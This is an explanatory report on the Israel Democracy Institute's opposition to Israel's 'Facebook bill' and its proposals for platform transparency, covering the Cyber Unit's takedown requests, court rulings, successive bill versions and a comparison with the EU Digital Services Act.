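# The Israel Democracy Institute on Social Media Regulation and Content Removal in Israel

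## The institute, Israeli law on online content and the bills since 2016

The Israel Democracy Institute (IDI) is an independent, nonpartisan research institute in Jerusalem. Since 2016 its researchers have opposed successive versions of the "Facebook bill", the common name for Israeli bills that would let courts order the removal of online content. They do not dispute that incitement on social media is a serious problem, but they propose legal duties of transparency, fair enforcement and appeal for large platforms, modelled partly on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services. Israel has enacted neither the bills nor these duties. Platforms still remove tens of thousands of items a year at the state's request. The procedure behind most of those requests has no statute of its own and rests on an internal document of the State Attorney's Office.

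Most of the institute's work on the subject comes from its *Democracy in the Digital Age Program*, which also studies cyber defence and the reuse of medical data. The program's head, Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, holds a doctorate in law from the Hebrew University. She wrote the code of journalistic ethics for Israel's public broadcaster, and in 2018–2019 she led a team from government, industry, academia and civil society that drafted a new privacy law. Rachel Aridor Hershkovitz, a researcher at IDI, is another main author on platform regulation. Asaf Wiener works at the Israel Internet Association (ISOC-IL), a non-profit that wrote several proposals jointly with IDI.

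### How content comes down in Israel

Platforms ordinarily remove posts under their own rules, without the Israeli state's involvement. The State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, noted in a special report of July 2026 that platforms, unlike television and radio, face no state regulation of the content they distribute. Instead, each platform applies its own community guidelines, which set out what users may post. Anyone, including a government ministry, can report a post for breaking them. The platform then decides whether to delete the post, restrict access to it, block the user or do nothing.

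Prosecutors can charge the author of a criminal post in court, but this is of little use when the author is anonymous or lives abroad. Some statutes forbid publishing certain information, such as the name of a complainant in a sex-offence case or identifying details in an adoption, and a judge can order its removal. Private parties can also sue. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reports restricting access to content alleged to violate Israel's defamation, harassment and adoption laws. In one reporting period it also restricted 656 items of Holocaust denial, which Israeli law prohibits.

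The state's broadest power to compel removal dates from 2017. In 2013, in *Tel Aviv-Jaffa District Commander v. Israel Internet Association*, Israel's Supreme Court had held that a police commander's power to close gambling premises did not extend to ordering internet providers to block a gambling site. ISOC-IL had brought that case on behalf of internet users at large. In July 2017 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, provided for such orders in a law on preventing offences through websites. A prosecutor authorised by the Attorney General can now ask a designated District Court judge to order companies that provide internet access, search or storage to remove content or restrict access to it.

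The 2017 law covers illegal gambling, paedophilic content, prostitution services, drug offences and the online activity of terrorist organisations. Police used it to block dozens of prostitution and paedophilia sites before turning to gambling, according to CTech's *Israeli Court Moves to Block Online Gambling Sites*. Cyber experts told CTech they doubted the method because it relies on local providers blacklisting domain names. Tel Aviv University keeps a public index of the blocked sites because it considers these powers in effect a tool of censorship that needs open scrutiny.

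The law's list of offences does not include incitement to violence, terror or racism, threats, or sexual harassment. The Facebook bill would cover these offences. Meanwhile, because the law does not cover them, the State Attorney's Office asks platforms to remove such content.

### The Cyber Unit's requests

The State Attorney's Office set up its Cyber Unit (formally the Cyber Department) in September 2015. The unit reviews posts sent by security agencies and ministries and does not search the internet itself. An examiner checks each post for a likely criminal offence, and a lawyer then checks it again. Posts about elected officials or very senior civil servants also need the State Attorney's personal approval.

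Under its written procedure, the unit may send a request to a platform only if the content appears to break Israeli criminal law and also breaks the platform's terms. The lawyers must then weigh the post's reach, severity and potential to spread against freedom of expression and access to information. Several platforms give the unit "reliable reporter" status, so its reports get priority. In 2018, about 99% of its reports concerned terrorism or incitement to violence, and 87% went to Facebook.

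Sources differ on the number of requests in 2016, but the differences are small compared with the growth since then. JURIST's *Palestine rights groups warn against proposed Israel Facebook law* (2021) gives 2,421 requests for 2016 and more than 20,000 for 2020. The Supreme Court's 2021 judgment on the practice, *Adalah Legal Center for Arab Minority Rights in Israel v. State Attorney's Office*, gives 2,241 for 2016, citing the unit's own reports. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel, one of the petitioners in that case, put the number at 2,200, so JURIST may have transposed two digits. Ayelet Shaked, then justice minister, gave a lower figure in December 2016 of 1,755 requests, 71% of them fully met, as AFP reported in *Israel ministers approve bill to remove online 'incitement'* (2016).

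| Period | Requests reaching the unit | Requests sent to platforms | Share followed by removal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | no figure | 2,241 | 76.5% | Israel's Supreme Court |
| 2017 | no figure | 12,351 | 88% | Israel's Supreme Court |
| 2018 | no figure | 14,283 | 92% | Israel's Supreme Court |
| 2019 | no figure | 19,606 | 90% | Israel's Supreme Court |
| 2020 | no figure | more than 20,000 | no figure | JURIST |
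| 2021 | 8,600 | 7,300 | 82% | State Comptroller |
| 2022 | 38,500 | 28,000 | 85% | State Comptroller |
| 2023 | 80,000 | 54,300 | 86% | State Comptroller |
| January–September 2024 | 106,700 | 73,300 | 75% | State Comptroller |

The apparent fall between 2020 and 2021 may come from a change in counting, since a single report can hold dozens or even hundreds of links and the two series may not count the same thing. In the Comptroller's series, requests reaching the unit rose about twelvefold in under four years, partly because of the war that began in October 2023. The unit passed on 85% of the requests it received in 2021 and 69% in the first nine months of 2024, either because it became more selective or because those sending requests became less careful.

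Meta appears to comply more often than the average platform. Its compliance rate since October 2023 is 94%, according to internal company data reported in *Leaked Data Reveals Massive Israeli Campaign to Remove Pro-Palestine Posts* (Ahmed, Rodelo and colleagues, 2025). The Comptroller found that getting Telegram to comply is difficult even through the Justice Ministry.

It is harder to establish whether the unit keeps to its own conditions. Biddle (2026), in *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show*, described requests to Meta during the war with Iran that covered posts mourning Ayatollah Khamenei, posts supporting Iran's retaliatory attacks and depictions of missile impacts. Some of these requests cited only Meta's rules, not a breach of Israeli law. As written, such a request meets only half of the legal test, though the unit's lawyers may have found an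 offence and left it out. Meta replied that it assesses every report against its own policies, whoever sends it, and did not say how many of the Iran requests it had granted.

Adalah, a legal centre for Israel's Arab minority, and the Association for Civil Rights challenged the legality of the practice in the Supreme Court, which rejected their petition on 12 April 2021. Deputy President Hanan Melcer nevertheless disagreed with the state's argument that a mere request exercises no governmental power and so needs no legal authority. He reasoned that a request from a prosecutor's office is a governmental act, and needs at least a general authority in law, because the office deals with the platforms repeatedly and has other means of acting against them.

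Melcer found that authority in the government's residual power, which lets it act where the law has assigned a task to nobody else. Residual power cannot justify infringing a basic right, but Melcer held that the petitioners had not shown that the unit's requests infringed one. They had not made the platforms parties to the case, it was unclear how independently the platforms decided whether to remove content, and some of the removed accounts might have belonged to bots or foreigners. President Esther Hayut would have dismissed the petition for those defects without ruling on authority. Melcer also criticised the unit for poor records, limited public reporting and an unpublished procedure, and urged the state to consider detailed legislation and outside oversight.

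Shadmy and Shany (2021), in *Protection Gaps in Public Law Governing Cyberspace*, found the reasoning circular. (Yuval Shany is a senior fellow at IDI.) A user whose post is removed is told that it broke the community guidelines, but not that the state asked for its removal, so the petitioners lacked evidence largely because of the practice itself. Shadmy and Shany also noted that Facebook's Oversight Board, which the court had counted as a remedy, hears only a few of the many thousands of appeals it receives. The objection about evidence is strong, and the later figures do not resolve it, because a removal rate of 75% or 90% is equally consistent with a platform that independently judges well-chosen requests and one that defers to prosecutors.

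The ruling still applies, but within limits. In a March 2026 decision posted by the law firm Afik & Co. (2026), a court distinguished it from a case in which the police had asked Tether, a cryptocurrency company, to freeze an account. The court reasoned that a removal request is a single one-way communication, whereas the police and Tether had an ongoing exchange.

### Liability for users' posts

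In the United States, Section 230 of a 1996 law shields platforms from most civil liability for what their users post. Shadmy and Shany point out that Israel has no equivalent. A platform that leaves a post up after a warning from prosecutors may therefore face civil or even criminal proceedings, and they suggest that this risk makes a "voluntary" removal request hard to refuse.

The size of the risk depends on cases such as the one Bank Leumi, a large Israeli bank, filed in August 2026. According to Israel National News' *Bank Leumi files lawsuit against Meta over fake bank scams* (2026), the bank is claiming NIS 26.6 million from Meta for allowing fraudulent advertisements that impersonated it. Even a win for the bank might not apply to ordinary posts, because Meta is paid to run advertisements.

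Israeli law has a similar gap on platforms' duties. In 2024 the National Cyber Directorate, the government's cyber defence agency, mapped weaknesses in Israel's response to foreign influence online. One of them, the State Comptroller reported, was that no Israeli regulation requires platforms to manage risks or report openly on what they do. Lawmakers could address both gaps with conditional immunity, which protects a platform from liability for users' posts only while it meets set duties.

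### The bills since 2016

The first Facebook bill was a response to the wave of stabbing attacks that began in late 2015, which politicians and commentators called the "Facebook intifada". On 25 December 2016 a ministerial committee approved a bill allowing the government to ask a court to remove online incitement. Shaked said the platforms were already cooperating but should be required to. IDI immediately objected in a position paper to the ministers.

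When the Knesset passed the website law in July 2017, The Times of Israel's *To tackle online crime, Israel approves web censorship law* noted that the push for court-ordered removal of Facebook posts had so far failed. The bill to allow such removals was close to final approval in July 2018 when Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu stopped it. By then it covered much more than incitement to terror, and several lawmakers seem not to have noticed until journalists asked them about it, according to a Times of Israel report that Jews for Justice for Palestinians reposted as *Unwitting Israeli MKs almost pass law allowing sweeping internet censorship*. Netanyahu's party, Likud, said it wanted to return the bill to its original form.

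Gideon Sa'ar, justice minister in the government that replaced Netanyahu's in 2021, revived the bill. Ministers approved the new version on 27 December 2021, eight months after the Supreme Court had called for legislation. Shwartz Altshuler and Wiener had written to the ministerial committee asking for changes before approval. The new version did not become law either.

Two government committees examined online regulation more broadly in 2022. One, led by the director general of the Communications Ministry, dealt with regulating digital content platforms. The other, led by Eran Davidi, director general of the Justice Ministry, dealt with illegal content online. Earlier panels had studied related issues, but most of their recommendations were not carried out, according to *Regulation of Social Media in Israel* (2023), a paper from the Institute for National Security Studies, a Tel Aviv think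 tank. The paper blamed Israeli politics and the difficulty any country has in regulating global companies, and urged the incoming government to act on the two committees' reports.

That government, again under Netanyahu, did not. IDI and ISOC-IL researchers published their own outline for regulating social networks in 2023. The State Comptroller found that platform regulation had still not advanced by 2025. The Communications Ministry told the auditors in February 2025 that it was not directly responsible for regulating social networks.

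The same Knesset showed more interest in prosecuting speakers. According to 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, in November 2025 it received a bill, promoted by National Security Minister Itamar Ben Gvir, to let police investigate alleged incitement without oversight by the State Attorney's Office. Such a bill would not change the platforms' position, but it would remove the prosecutors' check on which posts become criminal cases.

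Israelis elected a new Knesset on 27 October 2026. On 18 November its first bills passed their preliminary reading, the first vote on a private member's bill. Israelinfo's *Кнессет 26 созыва утвердил в предварительном чтении первые законопроекты* (2026), a Russian-language report, lists five. Three would repeal two laws from the previous government's judicial overhaul and its communications law, which concerns broadcasters. The other two, both from Likud, concern recognising Hamas as a terrorist organisation and laying tefillin (a Jewish prayer ritual) in public. None of the five deals with content removal or platforms' duties, though a member may have tabled such a bill that has not yet come to a vote.

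## The Facebook bill and the institute's objections

### The government's case

A wave of stabbings that killed 47 Israelis in 2015 and 2016 prompted the first Facebook bill. According to *Israel's Proposed ‘Facebook Bill’* (Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor-Hershkovitz, 2018), Israeli security sources said that most of the attackers had acted alone after exposure to incitement on social networks. Even when police can find the author of such a post, a trial ends long after the post has spread. In *הסתה לטרור ברשת*, a position paper for ISOC-IL, Hacohen and Graiber Schwartz (2016) estimated that a platform needs about seven minutes to identify and remove a post. By then viewers may already have downloaded it, forwarded it and made new versions.

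Ministers also argued that the state could not depend on the platforms' goodwill. Gilad Erdan, then public security minister, complained that the companies refused some police requests and took a long time over others, The Jerusalem Post reported in December 2016. The state had no general means of compelling them. Members of the Knesset who revived the bill in January 2024, in the Knesset's *הצעת חוק מניעת ביצוע עבירות באמצעות פרסום באינטרנט (הסרת תוכן), התשפ"ד–2024* (2024), called it absurd that harmful content could stay online and spread while no authority could order a network to take it down. (The 2017 website law allows such orders, but only for a short list of offences.)

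Supporters could also point out that under the bill a judge would decide whether to remove a post. At present, prosecutors send requests and company employees rule on them, both out of public view. The version that reached the final reading in July 2018, the Knesset's *הצעת חוק למניעת ביצוע עבירות באמצעות פרסום באינטרנט (הסרת תוכן), התשע"ח–2018* (2018), would also have required the justice minister to report annually to the Knesset on these voluntary requests, including how many the platforms refused. Hacohen and Graiber Schwartz opposed the legislation but also thought a court, rather than a commercial company's employee, should decide on disputed posts.

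### What the 2021 bill would have allowed

Shwartz Altshuler and Wiener criticized Sa'ar's 2021 bill in a letter of objection to ministers, *התנגדות לטיוטת החוק למניעת הסתה ברשתות החברתיות, התשפ"ב-2021* (2021), as did 7amleh in its *Legal Analysis for the Bill for Preventing Incitement on Social Media, 2021* (2022). Both documents describe the same main terms. Many of the clauses they describe match the July 2018 text, which gives more detail on how those clauses would work.

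A prosecutor would need written approval from the Attorney General, or someone the Attorney General had authorised, before seeking a post's removal. Ynetnews reported in *Israeli ministers vote to advance online censorship bill* that individuals and organisations could petition the court themselves, but 7amleh interpreted the bill as allowing only the state's prosecutor to apply.

The application would go to a district court judge, who would have to be convinced that publishing the content was a criminal offence. The judge would also have to find a real possibility that leaving it online would harm a person's safety, public safety or state security. According to the bill's explanatory notes, the state would not have to prove every element of the offence to the standard of a criminal trial.

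The judge would normally summon the author and the website's owner or operator, but could issue the order with only the state present. The judge could rely on secret evidence and on evidence that a criminal court would not admit. Under the 2018 text, the prosecutor would show secret material to the judge alone. If the judge agreed that disclosure might damage an investigation, a security interest or another important public interest, the other side would receive a summary at most. If the judge disagreed, the prosecutor could withdraw the material, and the judge would have to ignore it.

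An order could bind search engines as well as the website, and could cover copies posted before the order or within six months after it. Under the 2018 text, a senior official rather than the judge would decide which copies to pursue, but anyone affected could challenge that decision in court. The judge would have up to 48 hours to decide an urgent application. People the court had not heard could ask it to reconsider, as could organisations that defend the public interest online. The bill also allowed appeals within 30 days.

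### The institute's objections

IDI's researchers accepted that the state should sometimes compel removal. In an op-ed on an early version of the bill, Shwartz-Altshuler agreed that fighting terrorism justifies some limits on speech. The 2021 letter also endorsed forced removal in extreme cases. The dispute was over which posts the power should cover and how much the state should have to prove.

The bill did not list the offences it covered, so it applied to all of them, including sedition, insulting a public servant and contempt of court as well as incitement to murder, although ministers spoke of terrorism. Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor-Hershkovitz report that during the 2018 committee debates, the Israel Courts Administration supported the bill as a way to remove content critical of judges. Revital Swid, a member of the Knesset who had sponsored a separate bill on incitement, proposed limiting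 the text to incitement to terror or, failing that, excluding offences such as insulting a public servant.

In that round, the government said it did not intend to use the power against offences that restrict expression, and prosecutors agreed that the Attorney General would issue guidelines. Shwartz Altshuler and Wiener replied that if everyone agreed some offences did not belong, the government should list the ones that did. Their argument was stronger, since a later Attorney General could change the guidelines without going back to the Knesset.

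The bill applied to any website open to all or part of the public, including those of newspapers in Israel and abroad. Shwartz Altshuler and Wiener compared this to the Press Ordinance, a British Mandate law that had let the interior minister censor newspapers. The usual reason for regulating social networks is that nobody checks posts before they appear. This does not apply to news sites, which have editors who answer for what they publish.

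**The bill's threshold for harm is too low.** In *Kol Ha'am*, a 1953 case about the government's suspension of a Communist newspaper, the Supreme Court held that the state may censor speech only when serious harm to a public interest is nearly certain. The bill required only a real possibility of harm. If a post urges a crowd to confront the police, violence is a real possibility, but the state would need further evidence to show near certainty, such as signs that an armed group was already acting on the post.

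Israel's Counter-Terrorism Law already uses the lower harm test for the crime of praising or supporting terrorism, as Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz noted in a May 2018 opinion for the Knesset, *הצעת חוק הסרת תוכן שפרסומו מהווה עבירה מרשת האינטרנט, התשע"ז–2016*. But in a prosecution under that law, the state must prove the crime at a full trial. The bill would have relaxed both the harm test and the standard of proof, and IDI's objection is strongest against that combination.

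Under the bill, a judge could rule on a post without hearing its author or recording reasons, even when the police knew who the author was and could bring charges. Shwartz Altshuler and Wiener saw no reason to think that a judge working without criminal procedure would protect speech better than an official. That goes too far, because a judge is independent of the prosecutor and the 2018 text allowed reconsideration and appeal. But both remedies come after the removal, so they do little for a post about a demonstration that is over before the appeal succeeds.

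**The procedure is too slow for its purpose.** The Attorney General's approval protects speech but delays the application, and the court could then take another 48 hours over a post that spreads in minutes. An order would also block the post for fewer people than a successful voluntary request would. Hacohen and Graiber Schwartz explained that platforms usually obey a national court by hiding a post from users in that country, but remove a post everywhere if it breaks their own rules. Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor-Hershkovitz argued that an Israeli order would not stop a boy in the Palestinian Authority from reading a call to stab Jews posted from Yemen.

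IDI also warned in its May 2018 opinion that the bill would force American companies to remove posts that the US Constitution protects. But if the companies hide a post only from users in Israel, Americans can still read it, and most of the conflict with the Constitution disappears.

### What the institute accepted and what it proposed

The government's original 2016 bill gave the power to courts for administrative matters, as the Knesset committee's lawyers explained in *מסמך רקע לקראת הדיון הקבוע ליום 22.11.2017* (2017). Amendments drafted by May 2018 moved it to designated district court judges and proposed near certainty as the test for harm to state security. Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz welcomed both changes. They also supported the annual report to the Knesset and a public notice giving the offence and case number for each decision. For threats to a person's safety, they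 were willing to keep the real possibility test, because life and bodily integrity weigh more than a general public interest. They asked the committee to drop "public safety" as a ground.

They would still have preferred that a court remove a post temporarily as part of a criminal case and restore it if there is no conviction. The institute's press release *Proposed Facebook Bill* set these temporary orders at 90 days.

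| Version | Court | Harm that justifies removal | Required likelihood | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bill, 2016 | Administrative | A person's safety, public safety, state security | Real possibility | Knesset |
| Final-reading text, July 2018 | District | A person's safety, state security, serious damage to the economy or vital infrastructure | Real possibility | Knesset |
| Sa'ar's bill, 2021 | District | A person's safety, public safety, state security | Real possibility | 7amleh |
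| Private bill, January 2024 | District | A person's safety, state security | Real possibility | Knesset |
| Private bill, January 2024 (separate ground) | District | A person's mental wellbeing | Near certainty | Knesset |

By July 2018 the committee had dropped public safety as a ground for removing content, as IDI wanted, but it had also dropped the near-certainty requirement and added damage to the economy as a ground. Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor-Hershkovitz warned that this version could let a court remove a newspaper column urging Israelis to stop paying taxes. Sa'ar's bill left out damage to the economy and restored public safety. The 2024 bill went further in one respect by letting a judge remove a post that endangered someone's mental wellbeing even if it broke no criminal law.

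In their 2021 letter Shwartz Altshuler and Wiener proposed adding a removal power to the 2017 website law instead of passing a separate one. It would apply only to social networks and to a closed list of offences:

- offences under the Counter-Terrorism Law;
- offences with an element of violence, such as incitement to physical violence;
- serious offences under the privacy and sexual harassment laws.

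The ordinary criminal and libel courts would still handle sedition, contempt of court, damage to a public servant's reputation and offences against public or religious feelings. The 2018 opinion also listed incitement to racism, which the 2021 letter omitted.

Under the letter's proposals, the state would have to show near certainty of harm to public safety. For harm to a person's safety, a real possibility would be enough, though the letter recommended the phrase "real risk" instead. A judge who held an ex parte hearing would have to record the reasons for doing so, and tighter rules would govern secret evidence. Users would see a label stating that an Israeli court had ordered the removal. Courts could not order a search engine to hide content until a criminal court had found that its author had committed an offence.

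For the listed offences, the letter called for a much faster procedure but set no time limit. The 2018 opinion suggests a way to save time. If the list were short, prosecutors could report applications to a senior official instead of waiting for approval. A shorter list would therefore ease the conflict between speed and protection but not remove it, because a judge who must decide quickly still has less time to hear the author.

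### Two posts under each version

Suppose one post urges readers to stab people at a named bus station, and another calls a named police officer a liar and a disgrace.

Under the 2021 bill, a prosecutor with the Attorney General's approval would ask a judge to order the removal of the stabbing post. The judge would very likely find an incitement offence and a real possibility that someone would be hurt. The order could cover the platform, search engines and copies of the post, and the judge could issue it without hearing from the author.

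Insulting a public servant is also a crime in Israel, so the police post might meet the bill's first condition. The prosecutor would still have to show a real possibility of harm, and an insult alone would probably not be enough. *The Facebook Bill Must Be Amended*, by Shwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute, listed insulting a state employee among the content that the 2018 bill would let the state remove. It overstated the danger by leaving out the requirement to show possible harm. But if the officer had just shot a protester, a prosecutor could argue that the post might set off a riot. The outcome would then depend on how one judge understood "public safety", perhaps without the post's author there to respond.

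Under IDI's version, the stabbing post would go through the faster track, and a label would mark its removal. The police post would not reach the judge, because the offence is not on the list. The officer could file a criminal complaint or sue for libel, and the Cyber Unit could still ask the platform to remove the post.

IDI's version is weak in the case ministers cared about most. If the person who wrote the stabbing post lives in Yemen, an Israeli criminal court may never convict them. Without a conviction, search engines could keep leading users to copies of the post on other sites.

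### Whether other democracies had such a law

Before the July 2018 committee vote, IDI said its researchers had found no legal precedent for the bill in any other democratic country. Shwartz Altshuler was more cautious, calling it the "widest application of such a law" in the democratic world in comments to JTA. Netanyahu, by then in opposition, said no democracy had a law like the 2021 bill, but The Jerusalem Post's *Ministers vote to advance Facebook law* described that bill as modelled on legislation in Germany, Australia and other Western countries.

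The German law, the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), took full effect in January 2018. It applied only to commercial networks with more than two million registered users in Germany and exempted journalism and private messaging, according to a comparison of foreign laws by Shwartz Altshuler and Wiener (2021), *הסרת תוכן פוגעני מרשת האינטרנט*. It also had a closed list of offences. The Israeli bill differed from it mainly because the German law did not let the authorities order the removal of a post. Under the German law, users complained, the network decided, and the state could fine a network that handled complaints badly.

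However, NetzDG was also strict about speech. Its list included the ordinary crime of insult, so it could have covered the post about the police officer. A network worried about fines had good reason to delete such a post without a judge reviewing it. Germany repealed most of the law in 2024, when the DSA replaced it.

The EU's regulation on terrorist content, adopted in April 2021 and applied since June 2022, is a closer match. An authority in a member state can order a hosting service to remove terrorist content within one hour. The authority need not be a court, it does not hear the content's author first, and it can forbid the service to tell the author for six weeks, with a possible extension. The regulation is harsher than the Israeli bill on these points but much narrower in scope, since it covers only terrorist content and exempts material published for journalism, education, art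 or research.

IDI's 2018 claim therefore holds for the bill's breadth, at least compared with these two laws, since neither covers every criminal offence on every website, but it no longer holds for the procedure. Shwartz Altshuler and Wiener wrote in December 2021 that no country allowed removal without notice to the author, but the EU had already adopted rules that allow notice to be withheld for a limited time. The EU rules combine a narrow category of content with a fast order, which is closer to IDI's counter-proposal than to Sa'ar's bill.

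### The objection of Palestinian rights groups

7amleh opposed the whole bill. It objected to the inclusion of terrorism and incitement offences, while IDI worried about offences unrelated to terrorism. 7amleh expected the state to use the terrorism and incitement offences against Palestinians who criticise the occupation, document violence by Israeli forces or publish evidence of human rights violations. It also expected many people to accept a removal, or stop posting, rather than pay to face the state and a large company in court. Someone might also have to fight a criminal charge over a post that another judge had already found to be an offence.

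IDI's list would partly address this objection by keeping sedition and insults to officials out of the fast procedure and by protecting news sites, including those that report on the army. Labels and recorded reasons would make orders easier to count and contest.

IDI's list changes little for incitement, though. According to 7amleh, 76% of the Cyber Unit's voluntary requests in 2019 concerned publications of groups that Israel defines as terrorist, and another 22% concerned alleged incitement to violence or terror. If prosecutors sought court orders in similar proportions, nearly all their applications would fall within the list.

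In its 2018 opinion, IDI cited the case of the poet Dareen Tatour to show how hard it is to tell poetry from incitement. Prosecutors had charged her with incitement to terror over a poem on Facebook that called on her people to resist. Yet IDI's list would include that charge, and a faster procedure would give a judge less time to distinguish poetry from incitement.

7amleh also saw no need for a new power. In 2020 the state filed 35 applications under the 2017 website law, covering 3,624 sites. Courts granted 31, and prosecutors withdrew the other four after getting the result they wanted. JURIST reported that Palestinian groups warned the bill would only strengthen the Cyber Unit's relationship with the platforms. 7amleh wanted police to question known authors under ordinary criminal law. For unknown authors, it would keep the voluntary requests but make them fully transparent and let human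 rights groups respond before a platform removes anything.

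## The institute's plan for transparency and accountability, compared with the Digital Services Act

A court order, even under IDI's narrower version, would cover only a small share of the content platforms handle, and much of what users complain about is legal. On 6 March 2022 the two government committees studying online regulation asked the public how Israel should deal with offensive content. IDI and ISOC-IL replied with a joint policy document, which the Israel Internet Association's *Proposal for Social Networks Regulation in Israel (March 2022)* (2022) summarizes in English.

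### Why the plan relies on accountability

The document compared three approaches under consideration abroad:

- making platforms liable for illegal posts, and outlawing some harmful content that is still legal;
- letting the government set minimum community guidelines that every platform must adopt;
- making platforms accountable to users and the state for how they enforce their own guidelines.

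IDI and ISOC-IL chose accountability because it would allow more supervision of platforms with less risk of government censorship of legal content. The liability approach would give platforms the same reason to delete doubtful posts as the fines under Germany's NetzDG did. Such deletions harm readers as well as the people who wrote the posts, and *Taking fundamental rights seriously in the Digital Services Act's platform liability regime* (Frosio and Geiger, 2023) examines the EU's liability rules from the standpoint of both groups. If the state controlled the guidelines, a government could suppress lawful speech through a platform's rules without passing a law against it.

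Accountability also has a drawback, since a platform with lax guidelines could enforce them perfectly and still leave up a great deal of abuse. The plan also gives the state some role in the guidelines, because a minister would determine their "sufficient scope". The danger is small if this means only that the guidelines must be detailed enough for users to understand. But if the minister could demand a rule on a particular subject, the plan would move towards the state control that the institute rejected.

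### How the plan would work

The plan builds on a bill that the Israel Internet Association (ISOC-IL) was already promoting with other civil society groups. It would add the new duties to the Consumer Protection Law and have the Consumer Protection and Fair Trade Authority enforce them, so Israel would not need a new regulator. In another paper, *Regulation between online platforms and business users in Israel*, the association argued that a business that advertises itself on a free social network can also be a consumer, and that public enforcement should concentrate on transparency.

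The duties would apply only to social networks, in line with IDI's 2021 call to keep news sites out of the Facebook bill. But the plan counts messaging services, including WhatsApp and Telegram, as social networks because much of the harmful content in Israel spreads through them. The duties would be hard to apply to WhatsApp because it cannot read encrypted private messages unless a user reports them. "Effective" enforcement there would mostly concern reported messages, public channels and decisions to block accounts.

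The law would apply to foreign companies regardless of their location or any clause in their terms of use. Israeli authorities would have jurisdiction over any proceeding between a network and a user in Israel. Every network above the minimum size would need a local representative for users, and the largest would also need a legal representative in Israel to receive court papers.

If Facebook deleted the post discussed earlier, which called a named police officer a liar, it would have to tell the author what it had done, why, and how to appeal, in the language of the post or of the user's interface. If the officer had reported the post and Facebook left it up, Facebook would have to tell the officer, who could appeal because the post was about them. Where necessary, Facebook would also have to notify the managers of an online community of decisions affecting it.

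Networks would publish yearly enforcement reports and identify their trusted flaggers, the organisations whose reports they prioritise. The largest would report in Hebrew and Arabic on their moderation of users in Israel. A separate yearly report, also in both languages, would cover moderation that followed a request from a government authority. Users could find out who had paid for an advertisement and why they were seeing it, and could block certain types of advertising. The minister would set limits on personalised advertising to minors and other vulnerable groups.

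The minister would also decide what details the reports must contain, including details about government requests. This is a weakness, because the minister belongs to the government whose requests the public would use the reports to check. Listing the main categories in the law would largely solve this problem.

### The thresholds in users

The basic duties would apply to a network once more than 3% of Israelis over the age of 13 use it. The heavier duties would apply once that share has stayed above 25% for more than three months. Israel has about 10.2 million people, roughly three-quarters of them over 13, so the thresholds come to about 230,000 and 1.9 million users. In December 2022, the outgoing communications minister proposed a threshold between the two, which would have regulated platforms with more than 500,000 users (Scheer, 2022, *Israel to crack down on social media companies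 to tackle offensive content*).

The DSA's heaviest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about 10% of its population. The same share of Israel's population would be about one million people. A network with 1.5 million Israeli users would therefore count as very large by the EU's proportional measure but would have only the basic duties under the Israeli plan. The EU is stricter with the smallest services because its basic rules have no minimum number of users, although small firms are exempt from most of the duties specific to platforms.

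Applying any user threshold requires a count of users. According to the Israeli law firm Herzog (2023), the Digital Services Act has required platforms to publish their EU user numbers since 17 February 2023, a year before most of its duties took effect. ISOC-IL's summary contains no such duty, so the consumer authority might have to rely on surveys or on figures that companies chose to provide.

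### The 2023 outline and immunity

Wiener, Shwartz Altshuler and Eyal Zilberman developed the proposals in *מתווה לאסדרת רשתות חברתיות בישראל*, their 2023 outline for regulating social networks. The 2022 plan had left out greater platform liability for users' posts, but the outline treated platforms' immunity as part of the problem. Yasur and Ring (2024) cited the outline in *לא עומדות בפרץ*, a study for ISOC-IL, to argue that platforms are immune in practice and so have no incentive to make their services safe for Israelis.

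This argument points towards conditional immunity, which Yasur and Ring described as the international trend, led by the EU. But it falls far short of a rule that would make a platform liable for its users' posts if, for example, it failed to publish a report. The evidence suggests that the institute's emphasis changed between 2022 and 2023, but not that it had worked out a system of conditional immunity.

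The DSA does not contain such a system either. Under EU law, a hosting service is not liable for an illegal post if it does not know about the post, or if it acts quickly once it does. The DSA's duties of transparency and fair procedure are separate from this rule, so a platform that breaks them risks a fine but does not lose its protection from liability for that reason.

Israel has no equivalent of Section 230, so it would also have to create the immunity before attaching conditions to it. Platforms already benefit from unsettled law and from being hard to sue. Conditional immunity would give them clear legal protection, which they now lack, in return for new duties. Whether the public gained would depend on how demanding those duties were and how much liability platforms face in practice today.

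### Duty by duty

| Subject | IDI and ISOC-IL plan, 2022 summary | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Community guidelines | Clear rules; effective, fair and equal enforcement | Clear terms; diligent, objective and proportionate enforcement that respects fundamental rights |
| Notice to the author | Reason for the decision and how to appeal | Facts, legal or contractual ground, any use of automation and how to appeal |
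| Complaints | Appeal by the author or by a person the content concerns | Free complaint by the author or whoever reported the content; outside dispute bodies |
| Removal orders | Compliance with authorities' instructions under Israeli law | Common requirements for orders; the power itself comes from national or other EU law |
| Public reports | Yearly; separate report on government requests | Yearly, or twice a year for the largest platforms; includes official orders |
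| Advertising | Advertiser's identity, reason for targeting, power to block types | Advertiser's identity and main targeting criteria; public archive on the largest platforms |
| Risk assessment | None | Yearly for the largest platforms |
| Independent audit | None | Yearly for the largest platforms |
| Researchers' access to data | None | Access to public data and, after vetting, to internal data |
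| Fines | No amount given | Up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

The institute's plan and the Digital Services Act are closest in how they treat individual users. The main difference is that a European user who loses an appeal to the platform can go to a certified dispute body outside the platform. The body's decision is not binding, but the platform must deal with the body in good faith. An Israeli user who lost an appeal would have to go to court, which few people would do over a single post.

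Like the DSA, the plan gives authorities no new power to remove content. A French authority that wants a post taken down needs a legal basis in French law or another EU law, and the DSA then governs what the order must contain and how the platform responds. Under the Israeli plan, networks would have to comply with any instruction that was valid under Israeli law, wherever they were based. This would make the 2017 website law easier to enforce abroad, and the Facebook bill too if the Knesset passed it. IDI's two campaigns therefore depend on each other, because strong jurisdiction over platforms is safer for speech if the removal powers behind it are narrow.

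The plan goes further than the DSA on informal government requests. The EU requires platforms to count formal orders from authorities and reports of illegal content, but not to publish a separate account of every informal request from a government. Israelis could compare a report from the platforms with the Cyber Unit's own figures.

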